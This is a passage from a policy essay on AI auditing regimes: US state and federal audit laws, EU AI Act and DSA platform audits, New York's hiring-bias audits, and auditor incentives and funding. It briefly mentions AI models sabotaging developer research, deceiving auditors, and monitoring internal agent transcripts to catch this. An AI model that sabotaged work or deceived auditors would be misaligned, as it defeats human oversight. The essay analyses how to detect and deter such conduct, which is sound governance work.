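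If a company commits in its framework to having staff read 1% of its internal agents' transcripts, an auditor can establish compliance by confirming that they read that share, even though 1% may be far too little to detect rare sabotage. The auditor could recommend reading more, but a company that promises less will generally find it easier to pass. The law limits this problem by listing subjects the framework must cover, including cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally. Even a narrow audit would improve on the Hugging Face inquiry, in which nobody outside OpenAI checked the company's claims about its current monitoring.

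A yearly audit works better for checking rules and governance than for checking models. Anthropic released four versions of Opus in just over five months of 2026, so an annual report could easily arrive after the company had replaced most of the models it covered.

### California sets rules for auditors

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, covers "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), auditors that the state recognises as having expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to develop application requirements, criteria for judging applicants and procedures for suspending IVOs. The law sets no deadline for approving the first IVO, although TNW had reported that the bill required the state to certify such organisations by January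 2028.

The agency must consider whether an applicant employs enough technical experts, can justify its methods, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. An approved organisation must report each year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

No developer has to hire an IVO. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" in a press release. Companies may still want an audit for use in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the law makes an audit that followed the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company could cite a good result in its defence, but the injured person could still win.

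An earlier version of the law would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards for AI systems, one for minimum legal compliance and one for advanced safety, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law instead requires the agency to convene working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must pay a fee, follow independence rules and display their registration number in advertisements. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. An analysis of the bill's 2025 version, prepared for the California Legislature, estimated that running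 the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

The independence rules became weaker before the law was finalized. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the final law mentions a ban only on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company could therefore wait until the report is finished. Brundage and colleagues proposed cooling-off periods to prevent this.

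The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the register for another reason. The Chamber's Laura Bennett called an earlier version "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal, which summarises legislative hearings. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, replied that business depends on audited accounts and that registered auditors could bring similar confidence to AI.

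Bennett's objection still applies, because registration does not prove skill. SB 813's criteria will apply to auditors that seek IVO status, while AB 1405 also lets other auditors register. A customer who sees a state registration number in an advertisement may not know the difference. But a register would at least show who is selling audits and give the state a way to remove dishonest firms.

California's criteria are due on the day Illinois's audit duty begins, so they may come too late to help Illinois developers choose their first auditors. Virginia is further behind. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), it has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

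### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, the makers of these models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act lets the makers do the testing themselves.

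The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commits companies that sign its safety chapter to having qualified outsiders evaluate these models as well. The two main exceptions are for a model that is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, and for a company that looked for a qualified evaluator in good time but could not find one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

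The European Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel helps it decide when to act. TNW reports that the panel began on 1 June 2026 with 60 experts, at least 80% of them from the EU and closely associated countries, and no more than three from any one country. The panel can issue an alert about a specific risk, which can lead to a Commission investigation, and a third of its members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

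Europe therefore has a public body that can insist on access, which the American states lack, but no general rule that an outsider must examine every powerful model. The requirements are weaker still for hiring software, which the AI Act classes as high-risk but usually lets vendors assess themselves. A July 2026 amendment also postponed the duties for this software to December 2027.

The UK's AISI has no legal power to demand a model, search a company's records or delay a release. It works by agreement with developers, who have often given it early access. But when it could not finish testing GPT-5.5, it had no way to compel OpenAI to let it finish.

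### Voluntary testing in Washington

In May 2026, the US government announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with some developers. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that the new agreements let officials evaluate models before release, and that agreements from Joe Biden's presidency were renegotiated.

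On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to write a framework for such testing within 60 days. Participating companies would submit models up to 30 days before release. Fortune reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) that the order rules out mandatory licensing and that the White House planned to show the framework only to selected companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". Smaller AI companies were also unhappy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

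Officials may be justified in keeping test questions about weapons or cyberattacks secret, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train on the answers. Secrecy about the basic rules is harder to justify, because it keeps the public from knowing which models officials test, what counts as a failure, and whether similar companies are treated alike.

"Voluntary" may also be misleading, because AI companies now have a strong reason to volunteer. In June the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for nearly three weeks, and it allowed them back after Anthropic had strengthened their security. OpenAI then worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in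 practice.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
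2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The voluntary safety pact that Trump and AI CEOs signed creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

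Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a large gap in the third layer. Desai complains in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article for Fortune, that the accord does not say who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, agree on a narrow set of tests and publish a favourable report. It could then say that it had kept its promise, just like a developer that had invited a thorough examination by people with no such ties.

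The article discloses that Schellman sells the kind of accredited assessment Desai recommends. This is a reason for caution about the recommendation, since accreditation could favour established firms over small research groups such as METR. It does not weaken the criticism, because the accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers everything from a company-wide audit to a few days of model tests.

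### A federal licence for auditors

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is the most detailed American plan, but it is still a discussion draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, back the draft, which is dated 2 June. It would require every large frontier developer to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year of enactment and to repeat the audit every six months. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would issue the licences.

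These auditors would have much stronger rights than the outside assessors at OpenAI. Developers would have to give them timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Developers could impose reasonable security rules, but the auditors would have to report any important limit on access. Their reports would go to CAISI, which could order extra audits after an incident or to check earlier findings.

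The draft also tries to stop conclusions from going out of date. An auditor who decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have seven days to tell CAISI. The developer would then have seven days to respond and, within 21 days of the auditor's report, would have to describe what it had done. This could take 28 days in all, less than the shortest gap between the four Opus releases. But these deadlines would start only once the auditor reached that decision, so the auditor would need to monitor closely enough to notice the change.

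Unlike an Illinois auditor, a federal auditor would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough as well as whether it had followed them. The draft defines "acceptable" precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, its expected toll would be 100 deaths, and an auditor who compared only averages would approve it if it were expected to save 101 lives. Many people would reject that trade-off, and no test can settle whether they are right. Congress or a regulator would be better placed to set the acceptable risk, leaving auditors to estimate whether a model exceeds it.

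The framework rules that the auditors would check, and the section establishing CAISI, would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. The first audits would be due after a year, so each company might face only four or five before the rules expired. Another section's title, "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development", suggests that the federal audit duty might override Illinois's.

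### What makes an assessor qualified?

AI auditors have no equivalent of the accountancy exam, and the people closest to being qualified have different skills. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand models and possible attacks, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine company controls and evidence. Neither background is enough for a whole audit. An accountant may confirm that staff approved every release but be unable to tell whether the safety tests made sense. A machine learning researcher may spot a bad test but never ask whether anyone had the authority to stop the release.

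Some organisations are trying to combine the two. According to Desai, the main American accountants' association and the company AIUC now offer a joint service. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of how a company protects its customers' data, with technical tests of AI agents, which assessors repeat every three months. That could suit a vendor of hiring software, but it seems much less suited to deciding whether a new frontier model is likely to sabotage its developer's research.

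Chiodo's rule would be stricter, requiring the audit team to have a counterpart for every role on the development team. But one person can often cover several roles, and an audit of safeguards against biological weapons does not need an expert on how fast the company's data centres run. A more practical rule would require the team to include someone qualified to judge each part of the company that bears on the audit's conclusion, and the audit report to name any part that nobody on the team could judge.

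Even an expert auditor will not help if given the wrong task. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It says New York City's audit law for hiring tools seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A good scheme therefore has to choose what to assess by the harm at stake, which may be hard to measure, rather than by what assessors already know how to test. Even then, as the organisation's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains, it is difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and experts agree little on which risks matter most.

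### Are there enough assessors?

Nobody can reliably count qualified assessors until there is an agreed qualification. California's register may provide a first count in 2029, though only of people who sell a certain kind of audit. The field seems small so far. METR listed 15 model evaluations in three and a half years, AVERI planned for a staff of 14, and the European code makes provision for companies that cannot find an evaluator.

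The more thorough the audits have to be, the worse the shortage will be. Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI, with six people for four months, amounts to two person-years of work. If six developers each needed an audit of that size every six months, the total would be 24 person-years a year. Existing organisations might manage that with some hiring. If Chiodo's rule meant a team of 30 for each audit, the total would rise to 120 person-years, not counting audits of hiring tools.

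Strict independence rules would further shrink the supply of auditors. The draft federal law would license only auditors that had shown they were independent of the AI industry. A strict reading could exclude Accenture, which helps clients deploy AI, and make it unclear whether research groups qualify if they accept free API credits or employ people who recently left a developer. A looser reading would allow more expertise but also more conflicts of interest. Regulators could ease this tradeoff by applying the strictest rules to the people who lead an audit and sign its conclusion, while letting specialists with disclosed past ties advise on technical points.

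### Government inspectors or private auditors?

The Center for Democracy and Technology describes several possible ways to organize assessment, including officially certified private assessors, a single independent testing body, and a government office that approves AI systems before release. The main choice is whether public employees or private auditors should do most of the inspecting.

| Who inspects | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
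|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectors | Can use classified knowledge, but pay less than AI companies | Have no client to please, but face political pressure | Can act before release if they have access and staff |
| Licensed private auditors | Can pay more and assemble mixed teams | May want the developer's business again | Can expand as demand grows, once licensed |
| Private auditors with government checks | Private firms supply most of the staff, and officials supply secret information | Each can expose the other's mistakes | Routine work can continue while officials handle urgent cases |

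Government inspectors have the clearest advantage on dangers to national security. They can compare a model's advice on making a weapon with information that no private firm is allowed to see. They can also have powers, such as stopping a release, that would be alarming if a private firm held them. But the secret American framework shows that an inspector can be independent of companies without being accountable to the public. An administration could go easy on a company it favours or punish one it dislikes, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

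Private auditors are easier to add and to replace. The Transparency Coalition compares them with accounting firms, which risk their reputation whenever they approve a company's books, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after the fraud at its client Enron. But reputation protects the public less when failures stay hidden. If an auditor overlooks a model's tendency to deceive, years might pass before anyone finds out, and the developer could have replaced the model many times by then. How much an auditor cares about its public reputation also depends on who chooses and pays it.

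A mixed system seems best for frontier developers. Private teams would do most of the assessment work, while a public body would license them, read their unredacted reports and repeat a sample of their checks. Ordinary hiring tools need less secrecy and are far more numerous, so private auditors could do nearly all of the assessment work under public rules, with officials investigating complaints.

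The public body would still need enough experts of its own to recognise a bad audit. The draft federal law authorises $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and lets it pay technical staff outside the normal government scale, up to the Vice President's salary. Leading AI companies can easily offer a good researcher a higher salary. A regulator that could not recruit enough experts would have to judge auditors mainly on their paperwork, and might license firms that write good plans but do poor audits.

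## What happened when audits of algorithms became compulsory?

New York City has required independent audits of hiring software since July 2023. The European Union requires independent audits of its largest online platforms, which published their first reports in late 2024. The EU's AI Act will also require outside checks on some high-risk products, but the EU postponed those requirements before they took effect.

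### New York's bias audits

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion in New York City. Each employer must have the tool checked for bias every year by an independent auditor, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio, which compares how often people in different groups get a favourable result from the tool. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software passes 60 of the men and 39 of the women to the next stage. The selection rates are 30% for men and 26% for women. Dividing each rate by the higher one gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.87 for women. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of race and sex.

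American employers usually judge such ratios by the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though doing so might break other laws.

Some tools score people instead of selecting them, and for these the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This comparison can miss a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

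### Why nobody can count the missing audits

For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched 391 employers' websites for the audit results about four months after the law took effect. They searched as if they were applying for jobs and spent up to 30 minutes on each site. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

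These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers them. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software, and only one would need an audit because it gave the software's scores more weight than any other factor.

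An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. The employer may not use such software, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit and have chosen not to publish it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". The 14 audits would mean 70% compliance if the law covered only 20 of the 267 employers, but 7% if it covered 200. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

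Some of the 17 experts and practitioners interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that software vendors and large employers had helped to create this uncertainty through lobbying that weakened the definition of a covered tool. Civil society groups had warned the city that employers would use the definition to declare themselves exempt.

An employer with a bad result may also have more to lose by publishing it than by staying silent. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Several audit firms said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, although people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Selective publication would explain the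 difference, but the researchers could not prove that it was the cause.

### What the published audits left out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The earlier study found a much lower share of individual ratios below 0.8, but the two results are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

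Missing information about applicants made even the favourable ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n* known applicants, and another *x* applicants of unknown background might all belong to the group, its true selection rate lies between

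s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

In the earlier example, 39 of 150 women passed. Suppose the software also assessed 50 people whose sex the employer did not record. If all 50 were women who failed, the women's rate would be 39 out of 200, or 19.5%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.87 to 0.65. If all 50 were women who passed, the ratio would rise to 1.48. Where the audits gave enough information for this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

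The missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of backgrounds as the known applicants, 28% of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

The law allows auditors to use "test data" instead of real applicants' records when an employer has too few of them, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In some cases the auditor generated random scores with a computer program. Random scores tend to be similar across groups whatever the real software does, so an audit based on them provides no information about the tool.

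Auditors also had trouble getting data, because the law applies to employers but vendors often hold the records. One person interviewed by Groves and colleagues described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data for an audit, and said that a dishonest auditor could easily choose records that gave excellent results. Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women.

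### Checking the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

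Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies published the results. Their firm, DCI Consulting, performs bias audits itself and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied. All 32 companies had already published something, so the comparison does not show how many other companies should have.

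The department relied mainly on complaints to find those others, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Applicants also have little reason to call, since they rarely know what software an employer uses or how much weight the employer gives it.

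The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources kept it from doing more than responding to complaints. But most calls were misrouted, so it was unlikely to see such evidence. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but refused to look into why there were so few complaints or to set up ways of finding violations without them. Employers that posted nothing therefore still faced little risk of enforcement.

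That may be changing under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and names algorithmic decisions among the commissioner's priorities. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

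### Europe's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors a much wider task. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they meet duties such as protecting children and reducing risks to society. According to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*, auditors assessed the first 19 services against 178 obligations.

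EY, Deloitte and KPMG did most of the early audits. Van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank (2024), who work for KPMG, reported that 18 of the 19 services received adverse or qualified overall opinions in the first year, meaning that the company had failed to comply or had complied only with important exceptions.

The auditors' conclusions on individual points were much more favourable. KPMG (2026) found that 72% were positive, 17% positive with comments and 11% negative. A service could do well on most obligations and still get a poor overall opinion because of a few failures. In the second year, 79% of conclusions were positive and 6% were negative. The platforms may have improved, but the group had also grown to 23 services, and auditors may have become easier to satisfy.

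*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first public audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to examine how auditors had reached some of these conclusions. The auditors used very different evidence to assess compliance with the same duties.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence to cover the whole period |
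| Do not use profiles of children to target advertising | Said the system identified children with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figure | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect children, because of a Commission investigation |
| Do not target advertising using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that contracts made advertisers responsible for their data | Tested whether the system blocked banned keywords |

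KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where the firm admitted that it lacked evidence, while YouTube received positive conclusions on claims without published figures. If that pattern continues, companies whose auditors are frank about the limits of their work will look worse than companies with vaguer auditors. However, Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the audit reports, and the confidential versions may contain more evidence.

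The platforms also influenced the standards they were audited against. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that the reports disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. They could do this because the law does not define key terms, such as the "plain and intelligible language" in which platforms must explain their recommendations.

FTI Consulting, the first firm to audit X, was more critical. It issued negative opinions even on matters that the European Commission was already investigating, including how X managed risks to society. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) says this broke with a norm that the three large firms were trying to establish. X later chose a different auditor. It may have had other reasons, but the change may still make other auditors wary of criticising their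 clients.

### The supervisory fee

The platforms negotiate audit prices with the firms they hire, and those prices are much less visible than the annual fee the Commission charges them for public supervision. That fee depends on how many users they have in the EU. Meta expected to pay €11 million in supervision fees for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

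The method of counting users affects how competitors split the bill. Suppose supervision costs €50 million, and a platform has 200 million of the 2 billion users counted across all platforms. In a simple proportional scheme, it would pay €5 million. If, under a different method, the platform had only 150 million users, it would pay about €3.8 million and the others would pay the difference.

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, and on 10 September 2025, on procedural grounds, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set them. According to the European law journal eucrim, the Commission had adopted its method of counting users in decisions addressed to individual companies. The court ruled that the method had to be adopted in a delegated act, a type of general rule that the European Parliament and member states can block.

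The companies still had to pay. The court found no error in the duty to pay and kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after its judgments became final, so that the Commission could correct the procedure. It also accepted that the Commission could use one method for all platforms. Tar and Newman (2025), in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, point out that the court did not decide whether the Commission could fairly rely on other companies' estimates of user numbers.

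### Europe's delayed checks on high-risk products

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Vendors of hiring software and most makers of systems for schools or lenders can do the assessment themselves.

Two groups of AI systems may need assessment by an outside body, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the EU's AI Act. The first is some biometric systems, which identify or categorise people by features such as their faces. These need outside assessment if their makers have not fully followed official technical standards. The second is AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as many medical devices, so a hospital scanner that uses AI may be assessed. Software that rejects thousands of job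 applicants may get no outside assessment.

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that verifying one high-risk system would cost €3,000 to €7,500, plus €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements. At roughly €100 an hour, the verification budget would pay for 30 to 75 hours of an expert's time. That may be enough to review a vendor's documents and run some tests, but it would leave little time to investigate suspicious results.

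The bodies that would do this work are also not ready, because national authorities must approve them first. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence*, a statement from the association of bodies that assess medical devices, predicts that approvals under the Act may not begin until early 2027. That would leave approved assessors less than two years to examine products before the new deadline. Team-NB's members would be paid for these assessments, but they also know how long approvals usually take.

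The duties for hiring tools and similar systems were due to begin in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement mainly to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for supervision and assessment. The European Commission had warned that these delays could greatly increase the cost of complying.

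Postponing the Act's requirements was reasonable for products that need outside assessment, because there were not yet any assessors for their makers to hire. The case is weaker for hiring software, because its vendors did not need an outside assessor, although late standards made it harder for them to know exactly what to do. Job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

Even when the system is running, the maker will have a contract with the body that assesses its product. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) notes that scholars have criticised this arrangement, which resembles the one between platforms and their auditors under the DSA.

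### Why some audits revealed more than others

The most revealing checks tested what a system did instead of relying on its owner's description. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. Researchers created accounts that never commented on anything, yet TikTok explained 34% of the videos it recommended to them with "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only that TikTok offered explanations would have missed that these were false.

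Solarova and colleagues want auditors to use such simulated users more widely. To check the ban on profiling children, for example, an auditor could create accounts for a 15-year-old and a 25-year-old, have both watch videos about running, and see whether the younger one starts getting ads for running shoes. Facebook and Instagram would be even easier to test, because Meta said it showed no ads to users it identified as minors.

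Auditors can do much the same for hiring tools by submitting paired CVs and applying the employer's own cut-off score. The auditor would choose the applicants' characteristics, so none would be unknown. The auditor would still need real records to check whether the tool had treated past applicants fairly.

Outsiders also learn more from audits they can compare. DSA reports are public and cover a common set of duties, so researchers could see that two auditors had accepted very different evidence. In New York each employer chooses where to post its own report, and some overwrote the first year's report with the second year's. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and often could not tell whether the software had changed in between. They recommend that employers send every audit to a public archive.

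Under the DSA, an auditor who gives a negative opinion must recommend improvements, and the Commission can use the report in its own investigations. Local Law 144 requires no improvement after a bad result, although some auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that clients had begun to manage their data better. One client gave its auditor full access only after the first results suggested a problem.

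A public archive and a duty to fix problems would still miss employers that declare themselves exempt. A city could instead require every large employer to state whether it uses hiring software, name the product and explain how much weight it gives the results. Officials could then check a random sample of those statements, including exemption claims. If 20 of 100 sampled exemption claims were false, officials could estimate that about 20% of all such claims were false, give or take about 8 percentage points.

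## Who should pay for audits?

Debates about paying for AI audits often merge three questions: who provides the money, who chooses the auditor, and who sees the result. Legislators can decide each one separately. Illinois will make large developers hire and pay their own auditors. It could instead have charged them the same amount and let a public body choose the auditor and receive the full report, which would have given the auditor much less reason to please the developer.

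| Who provides the money | Who usually chooses the assessor | Who usually sees the full result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, directly | The developer | The developer, and sometimes a regulator | Financial audits, credit ratings |
| Developers, through a pool or at a fixed price | A neutral body | The developer and the regulator | Pollution audits in Gujarat, India |
| Developers, through a levy or fee | A public agency, which does the work itself | The agency | US drug review |
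| Taxpayers | The government | The government | The UK's AISI |
| Charities | The assessor takes on the work itself, but often needs the developer's consent | The assessor and the developer | METR |
| Customers or insurers, indirectly | The developer, from an approved list | The developer, and customers who ask | Certification of AI agents |

### Why developers should pay, and what can go wrong

The main argument for charging developers is that they keep the profits from AI while other people bear much of the risk. For example, Hugging Face had to deal with an attack that came from OpenAI's testing. If developers pay for inspection, the price of their products includes more of the cost of making them safely.

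The largest developers can also afford to pay for audits. Auditing six developers would take 24 person-years a year, by the earlier estimate, and cost $12 million at an assumed $500,000 per person-year. Computing would add about $5 million if each of the 12 audits used as much as the Hugging Face inquiry. The total, about $17 million, is 0.03% of the annualised revenue of OpenAI alone, which The Wall Street Journal put at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026.

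The main argument against is that a paying client can buy leniency without offering a bribe. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years, so the contract is worth $10 million. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $3 million on average. Leniency is the more profitable choice when

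d × V > q × L,

where *V* is the value of the contract, *d* is the added risk of losing it after an honest report, *q* is the chance that someone exposes a lenient one, and *L* is what the auditor would then lose. With a 5% chance of exposure, *L* would have to exceed $60 million to make honesty pay. If someone regularly rechecked the auditor's work and raised that chance to 20%, $15 million would be enough. If a neutral body chose the auditor, *d* would fall close to zero.

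Many auditors would report honestly anyway. But when clients do the choosing, the honest ones may get less work.

### The developer hires its auditor

Most current laws and pledges, including the Illinois law and the White House accord, let the developer choose its auditor. This has practical advantages. A developer can pick someone who understands its technology, and an auditor already familiar with the company needs less time to prepare. The supply of auditors can also grow quickly when there is money to earn. Deloitte, EY and PwC are all developing AI audit services, according to Scottish Financial News' *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier*.

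*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compares audit systems in nine American and European industries, including aviation, nuclear power and finance. It describes auditors chosen by the company they audit as flexible and well resourced, but likely to be lenient because they want to be rehired.

Financial auditing has relied on this arrangement for decades, under increasing supervision. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a non-profit corporation to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. The act also restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

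The supervisors still find audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, but their review of audits from 2025 found significantly fewer than the year before, the Journal of Accountancy reported. Auditors may have become more careful, or inspectors may have become less strict.

Auditors also come to have a financial interest in keeping the rules that create their work. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 American accounting firms were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees that they could lose if the SEC relaxed some of the post-Enron rules. Those rules may be worth keeping, but the firms that sell the audits are poor judges of that. AI auditors, including those who now advise lawmakers, will be poor judges of AI audit rules for the same reason.

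Credit ratings are a more worrying precedent. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of how this affects ratings. In the first, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The second compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

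In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront. Without a similar rule for AI audits, a developer could ask three auditors for a first impression and hire only the most favourable one. Charging upfront would make this more expensive, but a rich developer could still pay all three and publish only one report.

A regulator could prevent companies from hiding audits they paid for by making auditors register each audit before they start, as American law requires for many drug trials. The public would then see when a report was missing. New York City has no such register for hiring software, and some employers there paid for a bias audit and never posted it.

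Price competition can also drive out careful work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that good rules protect auditors who work properly "from being undercut by those who don't". The author would benefit from such rules, but a large experiment in India found that such undercutting does happen.

### The Gujarat experiment

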